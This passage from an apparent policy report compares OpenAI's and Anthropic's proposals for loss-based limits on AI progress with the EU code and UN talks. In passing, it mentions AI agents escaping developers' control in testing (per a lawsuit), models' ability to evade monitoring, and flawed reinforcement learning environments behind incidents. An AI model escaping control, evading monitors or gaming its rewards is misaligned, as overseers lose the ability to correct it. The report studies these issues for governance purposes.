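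Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He said he was eager to collaborate on shared measures and published Anthropic's loss figures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) describes these drawbacks in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

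Most importantly, loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers. Kaplan compared OpenAI's models on Anthropic's internal score for overall capability.

| Comparison | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost identical | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A lower loss means better prediction, so a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Kaplan also objects that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit on the first stage of training would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to recent incidents.

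Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026) gives an independent estimate of how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among models with downloadable weights and the same perplexity, capability still rose about 52% as fast as it did at the frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, progress that now takes a year would take up to about two years under a cap. Ivanov doubts whether the result transfers, partly because companies under a cap would put more effort into the stages the cap doesn't cover.

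Both companies measure loss on their own private code, so their figures are not comparable. A company with repetitive code could get a lower loss from an equally capable model. A fair comparison would require at least a common test text and someone to run the test. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's essays do not name an outside verifier, whereas Kaplan's reply discusses evaluators inside the companies and independent testers. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Kaplan also wants to track models' capability once all training is finished, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

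The two sides are closer than their argument over which measure to use suggests, because Pachocki never proposed using loss alone. They share an aim and part of a norm, which is that a company should not go further until it can monitor what it has built, but they have not agreed on a design requirement. Each may also benefit from a measure that makes its own models look good, and outsiders can check neither Anthropic's internal capability score nor OpenAI's code.

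The exchange has nevertheless changed some behaviour. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki admitting that publishing OpenAI's figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Anthropic responded twelve days later by publishing its own. This kind of cooperation, in which one party takes a small risk and the other reciprocates, can solve a coordination problem. However, disclosing old loss figures is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a new model, and a company willing to do the first may not do the second.

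California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, six days before Pachocki's essay, alleging that the company had lost control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. The lawsuit gave OpenAI another reason to appear cautious and could explain the proposal, though the proposal may still be sincere.

### Three cases and four conditions

The cases differ in several conditions that might make an agreement more likely to hold.

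| | EU code | UN Dialogue and citizens' track | OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Legal obligations began on 2 August 2025 | A date for the meeting, but none for a binding agreement | None |
| Neutral drafter | Thirteen independent experts, though campaigners disputed how neutral the process was | No binding text to draft | None; each company wrote its own proposal |
| Published reasons | Drafts with statements from the chairs, and high-level minutes of company workshops | Campaigners published their recommendations | Both companies published arguments and some data |
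| Cost for walking away | A company must prove compliance another way, and can be fined since August 2026 | None | None beyond reputation |
| Result | 21 full signatories and one partial | No citizens' track yet | Shared data, but no agreed limit |

The deadline probably helped the EU get an agreement, since the drafting was running late and the experts still finished before the obligations began. But the EU had all four conditions to some degree, so we can't tell from its success which of them mattered, or credit the agreement to the deadline and penalties alone. Each condition can be present or absent, which makes 16 combinations, and the three cases cover at most three of them.

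The cases also differ in ways the table leaves out. The EU spent more than nine months on its code, while Kaplan replied to Pachocki's essay within two weeks. The EU asked companies to accept procedures that many of them partly followed already, whereas OpenAI is asking its rivals to consider giving up a lead. The comparison would also miss private talks between two companies, whether or not they reached agreement, because such talks may not leave documents behind as a public body's negotiations do.

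A better test would keep most conditions the same and change one. The code provides a small example. xAI signed only one of the three chapters, although the deadline, drafting process and law were the same for all of them. Those shared conditions cannot explain the choice, so the reason must be something that differed between the chapters, such as their content or the burden of complying with them. Researchers could look for similar cases among the companies that signed in full by comparing what each did about a particular requirement before the code, after signing it and after August 2026, when breaking the requirement could first lead to a fine.
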